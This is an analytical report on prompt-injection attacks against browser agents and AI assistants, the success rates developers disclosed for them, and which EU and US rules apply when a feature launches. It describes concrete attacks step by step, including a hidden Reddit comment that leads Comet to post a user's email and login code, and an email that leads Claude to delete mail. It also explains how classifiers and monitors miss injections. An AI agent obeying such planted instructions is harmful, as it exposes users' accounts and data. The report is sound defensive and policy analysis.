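Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which generally prevents code from one origin from reading data from another. An origin is roughly a site's address (its protocol, domain name and port number). For example, a script on a recipe site can't read the mailbox open in the next tab. A site can allow exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), in which its server specifies which other sites may read its responses.

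These rules restrict the code on web pages but not the user, who can copy a message from one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent reads the page, decides what to do, and then clicks and types as the user would. If text on the recipe site leads the agent to open the mailbox, the browser treats this as the user opening their own mail, so neither rule applies.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call both protections "effectively useless" against such an attack. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and tested Comet while developing a similar agent.

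### Brave's attack on Comet

Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released Comet on 9 July 2025. Subscribers to the company's Max plan got it first, while others could join a waiting list, according to *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’* (Johnivan, 2025). *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the general desktop release came in October.

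Brave reported its attack to Perplexity on 25 July. In the demonstration, the attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. The user opens the page and clicks a button to summarise it. Comet's agent then looks up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requests a one-time login code. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, reads the code, and posts the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker can then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

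The data left through Reddit, the site the user was already visiting, so blocking unfamiliar domains would not have helped. The user had asked only for a summary, and Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs to be able to open email for that. They recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing clearly enough that nobody can enter it by accident. They also want the browser to treat page text as untrusted, check the agent's proposed actions against the user's request, and ask the user before any sensitive step.

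Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days and issued a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the problem seemed solved, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. After further testing, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

### An audit before launch

Perplexity had good reason to expect such attacks. In April 2025, three months before launch, it had hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several attacks in which a user asks for a summary of a hostile page and the agent sends the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Different pages imitated a security check, instructions for making the summary, or messages from the system or the user.

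One attack worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the fake system warning as fraudulent. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that models often resist injections because of how the text looks rather than where it came from.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But 16 days after launch, Brave reported another attack that began with a request for a summary and ended with the attacker obtaining data from Gmail. Perplexity may have blocked the attacks that Trail of Bits found without fixing the weakness behind them.

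Customers couldn't have weighed this when they installed Comet, because Trail of Bits didn't publish its account until February 2026. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists no third-party testing, internal safety results or safety framework for the browser. The entry is wrong about testing, since Perplexity did have Comet tested, but it shows how little an outsider could find.

### Perplexity's replies and later defences

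The security company LayerX found an attack it called CometJacking, which puts hostile instructions in a link's address. According to Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), the instructions tell the agent to consult its memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. A filter that checked only the text of web pages would miss them. Perplexity's reply to LayerX was less encouraging than its reply to Brave: it said it could not identify any security impact.

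In October 2025, ActiveFence, another security company, showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later reclassified the flaw as more serious, according to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

Perplexity then added more safeguards. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a panel that shows each action and a prompt that lets the user choose between browsing manually and letting Comet do it. The company also released BrowseSafe, which detects 91% of injections in web pages, according to The Decoder. Because it misses the other 9%, an attacker who kept trying would soon get through.

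The AI Agent Index places Comet at L4 or L5, the top of its autonomy scale, because its reviewers never saw the agent stop to ask for approval. This is hard to reconcile with the choice of modes that ICAI describes, unless the user chooses a mode once at the start and Comet doesn't ask for approval afterwards.

### What OpenAI said when it launched Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac on 21 October 2025, with the agent as a preview for paying users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that instructions hidden in a web page or email could make the agent steal data from logged-in sites or take actions the user didn't intend, and that OpenAI's safeguards would not stop every attack.

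The post also listed limits on the agent, which could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or open other apps and files on the computer. These limits reduced the damage a hijacked agent could do to the computer, but the bank account and mailbox remained exposed because they are on websites.

OpenAI cited "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming", meaning simulated attacks by testers, and referred readers to its July system card for ChatGPT agent. In the same post, OpenAI said it had added safeguards to Atlas for "new risks" from access to logged-in sites and browsing history. The card predated Atlas by three months, so readers could not use it to judge how well those safeguards worked.

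OpenAI's advice on supervision was inconsistent. The post told users to monitor the agent's activities, but chief executive Sam Altman said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to" (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times.

### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

The next day OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave more detail in the Twitter post mentioned earlier, most of which Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and said OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and built systems to detect and block attacks quickly. He also described two modes that depend on the user.

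In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's existing logins. This cuts off its access to most private data and sensitive systems, and ordinary software can enforce the restriction. The agent may still have personal details from the user's request or from ChatGPT's memory, which Atlas also used. Memory and web access were enough for Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. Logged-out mode can't handle tasks that require an account, such as answering email. Stuckey recommended logged-in mode only for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart.

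Watch Mode, which Operator also had, pauses the agent when the user leaves a sensitive site. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and Atlas kept working on both after he switched to another application. Two sites are a small sample, and OpenAI had promised the pause only on "specific" sensitive sites, but users couldn't rely on Watch Mode without knowing which sites it covered.

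Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. New attacks still appeared within days. Fortune (2025) describes a demonstration in which buttons on a web page secretly copied text to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked them. The attack didn't need access to private data, so logged-out mode would not necessarily have prevented it.

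### Hardening Atlas

By December 2025, OpenAI had trained the attacking model described earlier, which made Atlas resign on its user's behalf. It could test a draft attack in a simulator, receive a record of the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before its final attempt. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't have access to that reasoning.

OpenAI says the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

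This is better evidence of serious testing than a count of hours, but it doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the resignation attack and warned the user. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased.

OpenAI also advised users to give specific instructions instead of broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". But the user in its own demonstration had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI acknowledges that narrower requests make attacks harder but do not eliminate the risk.

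### Google's design for Chrome

An agent removes the separation between sites, and Google tried to restore some of it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which each task has two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from the first list but not act on them, and it can read, click and type on pages from the second. A separate "gating function", which never receives untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task.

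Under this design, an agent asked to summarise a Reddit page would have no reason to open Gmail, so the gating function should block access to it. The function could also put Reddit on the read-only list, which would prevent the agent from posting a reply. The protection would be weaker if a user asked the agent to compare a Reddit discussion with an email, because the agent would need access to both sites.

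Google added several other defences:

- A second model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so a hostile page can't address it directly.
- Ordinary software restricts any web address the agent writes to known, public addresses. This prevents the agent from adding a stolen password to an address, though its choice between permitted addresses could still reveal a little.
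- Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase or message, the agent "will try to" pause.
- A classifier checks every page for injections while the agent is working.

The critic and the gating function both rely on a model's judgement, so an attack that closely resembles the user's task could get past both. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the page shows a false account number, paying that account looks like what the user wanted. The final confirmation would then be the last chance to catch the mistake.

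Parker also says that Google initially implemented a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. The separate read-only list was therefore still a plan in December 2025, and the first release did less than the design describes.

### What each company disclosed

The table compares the disclosures around each launch. Google published its design while the agent features were still in preview.

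| | Comet, July 2025 | Atlas, October 2025 | Chrome's agent, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Launch coverage stressed privacy; Perplexity addressed prompt injection in later publications | Mistakes, and hidden instructions that could steal data or cause unwanted actions | Hidden instructions that could leak data or start financial transactions |
| Tests described | AI Agent Index found no internal results | Simulated attacks, with a reference to an earlier product's system card | Automated attacks using generated malicious sites |
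| Numbers given | None found by the index | Thousands of hours of testing; no attack success rate | No attack success rate |
| Independent testing | Trail of Bits audit in April 2025, published in February 2026 | None described in the launch post | None described; rewards of up to $20,000 for researchers who breach the defences |

OpenAI told its users more about the danger than Perplexity appears to have, and Google explained its defences in the most detail. None of the three published a success rate for attacks on its browser agent, although Google says it uses that rate internally to judge each engineering change. Companies can publish such figures, as Anthropic did for Claude's Chrome extension.

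An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters in December that third parties had worked on Atlas's defences since before launch, so outsiders may have tested it even though there are no independent results. Like Perplexity's audit, this work couldn't help customers judge the product while it remained unpublished.

### Comet and Atlas in late 2026

Atlas no longer exists. OpenAI, which had released it only for macOS, announced its closure on 9 July 2026 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the decision to new browser features elsewhere: a fuller browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for its Work mode, and a side chat in Chrome.

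The risk therefore moved to other products. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the desktop app is designed for "more capable" agentic work, including multiple tabs, account logins and downloads. At launch, OpenAI had presented the Atlas agent's inability to download files as a safeguard. If the agent in the new app can download them, OpenAI has removed that safeguard. Anyone who read only the Atlas launch post would have outdated information, though OpenAI has marked the post as describing a discontinued product.

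Comet still has its original name. *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) reports a new version for phones in October. A month earlier, Perplexity had begun charging for Comet's control of the browser, using credits from Computer, another of its products (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). Users who don't buy credits may be safer, since an assistant that can't click or type can do less harm.

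The newest complaint about Comet is about what the browser sends to Perplexity itself. On 27 November 2026, two Californian users filed a proposed class action over the setting "Allow Comet to access your browser history". They allege that after they turned it off, Comet still sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even when they hadn't opened the assistant. An address can contain private details, such as the name of a drug someone searched for at an online pharmacy.

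According to Infobae's *Demandan a Perplexity* (2026), the complaint says the setting was on by default and that the screen told users Comet sends data only when a requested task needs it. Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November, and the court hasn't ruled on the claims. Perplexity's privacy notice says the company records the browsing history of users with synced accounts, depending on their settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

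This wouldn't count as an attack under the trifecta, because no stranger's instructions are involved. But if the allegations are true, these users turned off a control and were still exposed to what they thought that would prevent.

### Can users judge the risk?

The developers' best argument is that they warned users and gave them ways to limit the danger. People already decide which websites to trust, and some may reasonably accept a small risk to get help with tedious tasks. OpenAI can also monitor attacks across all its users and block a new attack for everyone, which Willison considers a real advantage. The attacks on Comet and Atlas described above were demonstrations by researchers or enthusiasts, so they don't show that ordinary users were losing data in large numbers.

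Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said everyone needs to understand how to use agents responsibly. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones are safer largely because they tightly restrict what software can do. He thinks it is unfair to leave these security decisions to users.

The critics are more persuasive about logged-in browsing on the open web. Users can decide whether an agent should have access to their bank and enforce that with logged-out mode, but they can't judge whether a page contains hostile instructions. The attacker may have hidden them, and even a trusted site such as Reddit can display a stranger's comment. Watching the agent may not help if it finishes before the user understands why it opened Gmail. In the Anthropic study described earlier, few testers refused a dangerous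 command, which suggests that confirmation prompts would also fail to stop many attacks.

A warning also reaches only the person who installed the browser. Their mailbox contains messages from relatives, patients or clients who never agreed to the risk and can't switch on logged-out mode.

Users can choose whether to let the agent use their accounts, but to choose well they would need to know how often current attacks succeed when the agent is logged in, which sites trigger extra supervision, and whether the latest version still has the limits promised at launch. OpenAI warned Atlas users that an attack could succeed, but did not say whether to expect one success in 100 hostile pages or one in a million.

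## What developers published when features crossed the lines

Anthropic announced a browser agent in August 2025, between the launches of Comet and Atlas, and disclosed how often attacks on it had succeeded. The agent, an extension now called Claude in Chrome, works in the user's logged-in browser and, like Comet and Atlas, has all three properties in Meta's rule.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, run in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude skips most confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before the safeguards, an email posing as the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's messages. Meta's rule covers this kind of harm, but the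 trifecta doesn't.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as malicious form fields that people can't see. The new safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, but five successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%, so the test set may have been very small. With only 14 attempts, attacks with a true success rate of 19% would all fail about one time in 20.

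Anthropic didn't consider these results good enough for a general release. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, blocked Claude from financial sites and some other categories, and advised testers not to use it for legal or medical matters. Willison (2025) credited the company for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, it published a second post about its defences and said that improvements to them had informed the decision.

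Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports 2026 results in which the newest models resisted every attack in the company's first test, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers. Anthropic now also runs probes, which scan web content for injections, and a classifier that checks each action before Claude takes it. The table adds a figure from Anthropic's help page and one that VentureBeat took from the company's disclosures in spring 2026.

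| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Retired test, rerun in 2026 | Opus 5 | 0% | Not needed |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Human attackers in a browser, spring 2026 | Anthropic's newest at the time | 31.5% | Not given by VentureBeat |
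| Known attack techniques, help page | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Under 0.08% |

These numbers range from 0% to 31.5%, mostly because the tests differ. The help page's figure of fewer than one successful attack in 1,000 comes from techniques Anthropic already knew about, so someone who read only that page might underestimate the risk. In the harder test, the safeguards of November 2025 reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 by less than one percentage point, which casts doubt on how well they worked. Anthropic published that comparison only once it had better safeguards to offer.

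The harder test's results count only attacks that reached the model. Claude sometimes works through a task without opening the page that contains the hostile text, and Anthropic excludes those cases. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well a model resists injections, but a user would also want to know how often the model encounters one. If half of all planted attacks reached Opus 5, its 3.8% attack success rate would mean that 1.9% of planted attacks succeeded.

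With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, but its Fable 5 still failed in 0.3% of cases. Anthropic checked these failures by hand and says they were all low severity.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Most of these figures are the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attackers can try again. By the formula used earlier for filters, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

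Results for an older Anthropic model show that real success rates can fall well below this formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which a strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and more than 99% within 100. The attack evidently succeeded quickly against some targets and kept failing against others. The 63% measured within 100 attempts is about what the formula predicts for a model with a single-attempt rate of 1%.

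A developer can avoid this problem by publishing results for several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces such figures. On one benchmark, attackers targeting Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

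The ranking compares models, so it doesn't show how often an attack on a finished product would succeed. Sol could be safer than Opus 5 in a product with no outbound channel.

Large public contests are another check on developers' own numbers. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least one attack succeeded against each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the contest.

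### No successes in 720 attempts

The best result for a developer is the one described earlier, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code's auto mode and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible action that harmed the user, such as data theft, fraud or phishing for passwords.

Anthropic reports this result for three models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which could mean 720 attempts on each or 240 on each. It was almost certainly 720 on each, judging by the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Trajectory Labs tested in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With full access and no automated review, Sol failed in 19.03% of attempts, which matches 137 out of 720 but no whole number out of 240.

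The limits of about 0.4% and 4% given earlier come from the chance of n independent failures in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true success rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% gives a limit on p of roughly 3/n for large n. Here n is 720 if every attempt is independent, and 72 if the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way. With 240 attempts per model, the first limit would have been about 1.2%.

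The true rate may be far below these limits, but at 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. Zero successes in 720 is therefore a very good result that still doesn't rule out a serious risk from a persistent attacker.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attempt without it. With no safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode can have prevented only those two.

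Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model. Anthropic says every model in the comparison therefore faced attacks it had not seen. That is a fair point, but Anthropic trains new models on attacks that succeeded against earlier ones, so its newer models may be particularly good at resisting attacks that worked on Opus 4.7. Someone attacking Opus 5 would refine the attack against Opus 5 itself, as the attackers did with the 12 published defences described earlier.

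The comparison with OpenAI has limits too. Sol failed in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's automated review switched on, but OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

The same announcement included a less flattering result. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether auto mode's classifier would catch them. At first the classifier missed 12%. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate fell to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had withheld. Apollo tested only the classifier, while in Trajectory's test the model could refuse first. The 7% may therefore indicate how often the classifier would miss an attack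 that had already got past the model.

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory test, so Willison's wish for independent confirmation still seems reasonable. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed later in August that an attack on auto mode succeeded 80% of the time. That attack exploited the agent's software environment rather than injected instructions, so the Trajectory test did not cover it.

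### What the other laboratories report

VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026 and found that no two had reported the same thing. Anthropic published a 244-page document on 28 May with results for four kinds of agent use. OpenAI reported results for only one kind, connectors. Google had moved the subject out of its model card and into a separate safety framework. Meta published no model card for its closed model.

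Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest success rate any of them had published. VentureBeat argues that the figure is the only solid basis for comparison, even though it looks like a weakness, because the other three gave no comparable figure. Publishing a bad number gives critics and competitors something to quote, so companies have an incentive to publish nothing. Buyers could counter that incentive by treating a missing figure as a bad sign, but many users of a free or cheap assistant will never look for one.

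In 2025, OpenAI published system cards for two of its agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent, which reported how often each agent asked for confirmation. Both cards covered a feature as well as a model, so OpenAI had already shown that it could document a feature launch this way.

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can act across a user's apps and files and work on a project for hours. One version runs in the cloud, and the other can read files and run programs on the user's own computer.

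Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, calls it extraordinarily confusing and very powerful. He had to work out by experiment how the cloud version differs from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. These are the differences that matter most for the criteria:

- Its code can contact the internet. Users can restrict it to a list of domains, but the default appears to allow every site. In an ordinary chat, a proxy blocks this traffic, and Claude's equivalent allows only a short list of domains.
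- It has a full Chrome browser that can load sites and fill in forms. When a site needs a login, the user can take over, so the password never passes through the model.
- Its files remain available to later sessions. Willison had 171 folders from earlier sessions, and a change made in one session appeared immediately in others.
- It can run prompts on a schedule.

Once a user has connected a mailbox or uploaded private files, ChatGPT Work meets all three conditions of the trifecta. Willison tagged his post "lethal-trifecta". ChatGPT Work can also change things, retain files and work unattended. For example, it could download a document with hidden instructions on Monday and save it in the shared folder. A scheduled task might then open the document on Thursday, when nobody is watching and the code can still contact any site.

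By August, users could run Work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had published a system card for those models on 26 June, with a short section on training them to resist injections, according to Willison. That was 13 days before Work launched. A card like this can help a reader estimate how often the model will follow a stranger's instructions, but the damage also depends on Work's open network access and shared files, which an ordinary chat doesn't have.

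OpenAI's general page on prompt injection describes several layers of protection: training models to recognise untrusted instructions, automated monitoring that blocks attacks as they happen, and technical measures such as link checks and sandboxing. On 15 July, six days after the launch of Work, OpenAI published *GPT-Red*, a safety post on robustness.

These layers matter for Work, but users can't judge from a general description how effective they are there. A sandbox, for example, protects the user's computer from hostile code, but it does much less to protect files already inside the sandbox if the code can send them to any address. To assess the feature, users would need test results for sessions with the default network setting and for sessions that open files saved by earlier ones.

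Users may also find it hard to know which capabilities they have. In January, ordinary ChatGPT chats gained the ability to install software packages, but by August this no longer seemed to work. Willison had not noticed an announcement and wished OpenAI kept better records of such changes. A safety assessment of ChatGPT in January would have described a capability that later seemed to be gone.

### "Elevated Risk" labels

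OpenAI also uses a much shorter form of disclosure, an "Elevated Risk" label that it introduced with Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, along with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate.

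The label has two advantages over a system card. It applies to a feature regardless of which model is running. Users also see it when they are deciding whether to turn that feature on, whereas few would read a 244-page system card before connecting an agent to the internet.

OpenAI's label doesn't indicate how large the risk is. The company gives no attack success rate with it and has set no numerical threshold for when a feature should carry it. OpenAI says it will remove a label once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use, and the company itself decides when that has happened.

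A label on one feature is also a poor fit for the trifecta, which is about combinations of features. Internet access is much less dangerous in an agent that works on public code than in one that can read a company's customer records. OpenAI could adjust the label using the host's information about other settings, so that a user who turns on internet access sees a stronger warning if a mailbox is already connected.

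### Eleven launches compared

The table lists what developers had published when each feature launched, or soon afterwards where stated. Features that met more criteria didn't consistently come with more documentation. Comet met nearly all of them and came with no published test results. Auto mode gave Claude Code no new data or tools, but Anthropic published more test results for that change of default than most developers did for new agents.

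| Launch | Criteria met | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, February 2024 | Trifecta, if colleagues' messages count as untrusted | Launch post about data access, with nothing on prompt injection |
| Operator, January 2025 | Trifecta, state change | System card |
| Comet, July 2025 | Trifecta, state change, high autonomy | No test results that the AI Agent Index could find; Trail of Bits described its audit in February 2026 |
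| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Trifecta, state change | System card |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Trifecta, state change | Announcement with attack success rates |
| Claude's web_fetch tool for developers, September 2025 | Untrusted content and an outbound channel; private data depends on the application | Developer documentation that warned of a residual risk |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Trifecta, state change, persistence | Launch post with warnings and a reference to the July card for ChatGPT agent |
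| Chrome's agent, December 2025 (preview) | Trifecta, state change | Description of the security design, without an attack success rate |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Trifecta, state change, persistence, high autonomy | Launch announcement; system card for the GPT-5.6 models from June |
| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code, August 2026 | Higher autonomy | Announcement with results from outside testers, a study of human approval and real sessions |
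| Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps, announced October 2026 | Higher autonomy | Update to the August announcement, whose data cover only Claude Code |

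## Which existing duties a feature launch can trigger

Suppose a developer gives its assistant an inbox connector that can read and send email, without changing the model. The developer trained the model, which is among the most capable on the market. The assistant could already browse the web, so the connector completes the lethal trifecta. It also lets the assistant send messages that nobody can take back.

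Whether the developer has to document this depends largely on what each law regulates. Laws on advanced AI mostly regulate models, and this model hasn't changed. But the connector changes the product, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates, and the use of personal data, which the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official copy with the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to keep technical documentation about their models up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give information to companies that build on their models, and the Commission's *Annex XII* requires this information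 to cover how the model can interact with outside software.

If the model could already call tools, the connector would probably change little in either document. Users wouldn't see the documents anyway, because Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the training content.

Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't follow it have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

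### When a signatory must update its Model Report

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code comes closer to covering feature launches than any of the American laws. A signatory writes a Model Report explaining why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification.

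One example of such grounds in the code is a material change in the model's "affordances", roughly what its surroundings allow it to do, for instance through "access to additional tools". Another is a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems. The connector is both a new tool and a new integration. If it did undermine the justification, the developer would have to complete a full risk assessment and update the report before launch.

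But the justification concerns only systemic risks. Signatories must always assess four of these: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Privacy is on a longer list of risks to consider, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Prompt injection is not specific to those capabilities, since smaller models obeyed hidden instructions more often in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that even a leak of many mailboxes would not require an update.

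The conclusion is less certain for the power to send mail. Someone who could hijack an assistant in a million real accounts would have a good tool for manipulation, because people trust messages from friends and colleagues. If the developer's report had assumed that the model couldn't send messages from users' accounts, the connector would undermine the report. The code also requires signatories to state in advance the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, so a developer could list the power to send mail as one of those conditions.

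Two other clauses apply even if the developer considers the connector harmless. Signatories must keep a detailed, current description of how their model is integrated into AI systems, in case the AI Office asks for it. The connector would change that description. Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless exempt. The exemption for models whose capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed wouldn't apply, because the connector changes the model's affordances. The developer could still skip the update if, for example, it was going to release a more capable model within a month.

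The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days, with almost no redactions. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

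Tools could matter more for a model below the computing threshold. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve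 as the report.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports two readings. The phrase could cover connecting a model to an inbox, because the law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an inbox adds to what the system can influence. It could instead refer to further training. A frontier model is one that somebody trained, and the law counts the computing used for fine-tuning and "other material modifications" towards the threshold, which suggests that the legislature had further training in mind. The second reading seems stronger, so the connector probably wouldn't trigger a report.

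Even if it did, the risk summary would be about catastrophic risks rather than hijacked mailboxes. A catastrophic risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If each hijacked mailbox cost its owner $1,000, an attacker would have to take over more than a million of them in one incident. At the success rate of one in 2,000 used earlier, that would mean reaching about two billion users.

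SB 53 allows large developers to treat a feature launch as a reason for a new report, but doesn't require them to. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. A developer could write in its framework that giving a model the power to act in private accounts counts as a substantial modification, and California could then penalise it for ignoring that rule. The developer could later remove the rule, but it would have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

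New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same trigger. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that developers' frameworks must again explain when a modification is substantial enough to count. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that a dedicated state office will be able to issue rules to implement the Act. Those rules could presumably clarify whether a new feature ever counts as a substantial modification.

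The RAISE Act doesn't apply to companies that only build products on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that added the same connector to an assistant built on another company's model would not have to file a report, even if the connector were more dangerous in the start-up's product.

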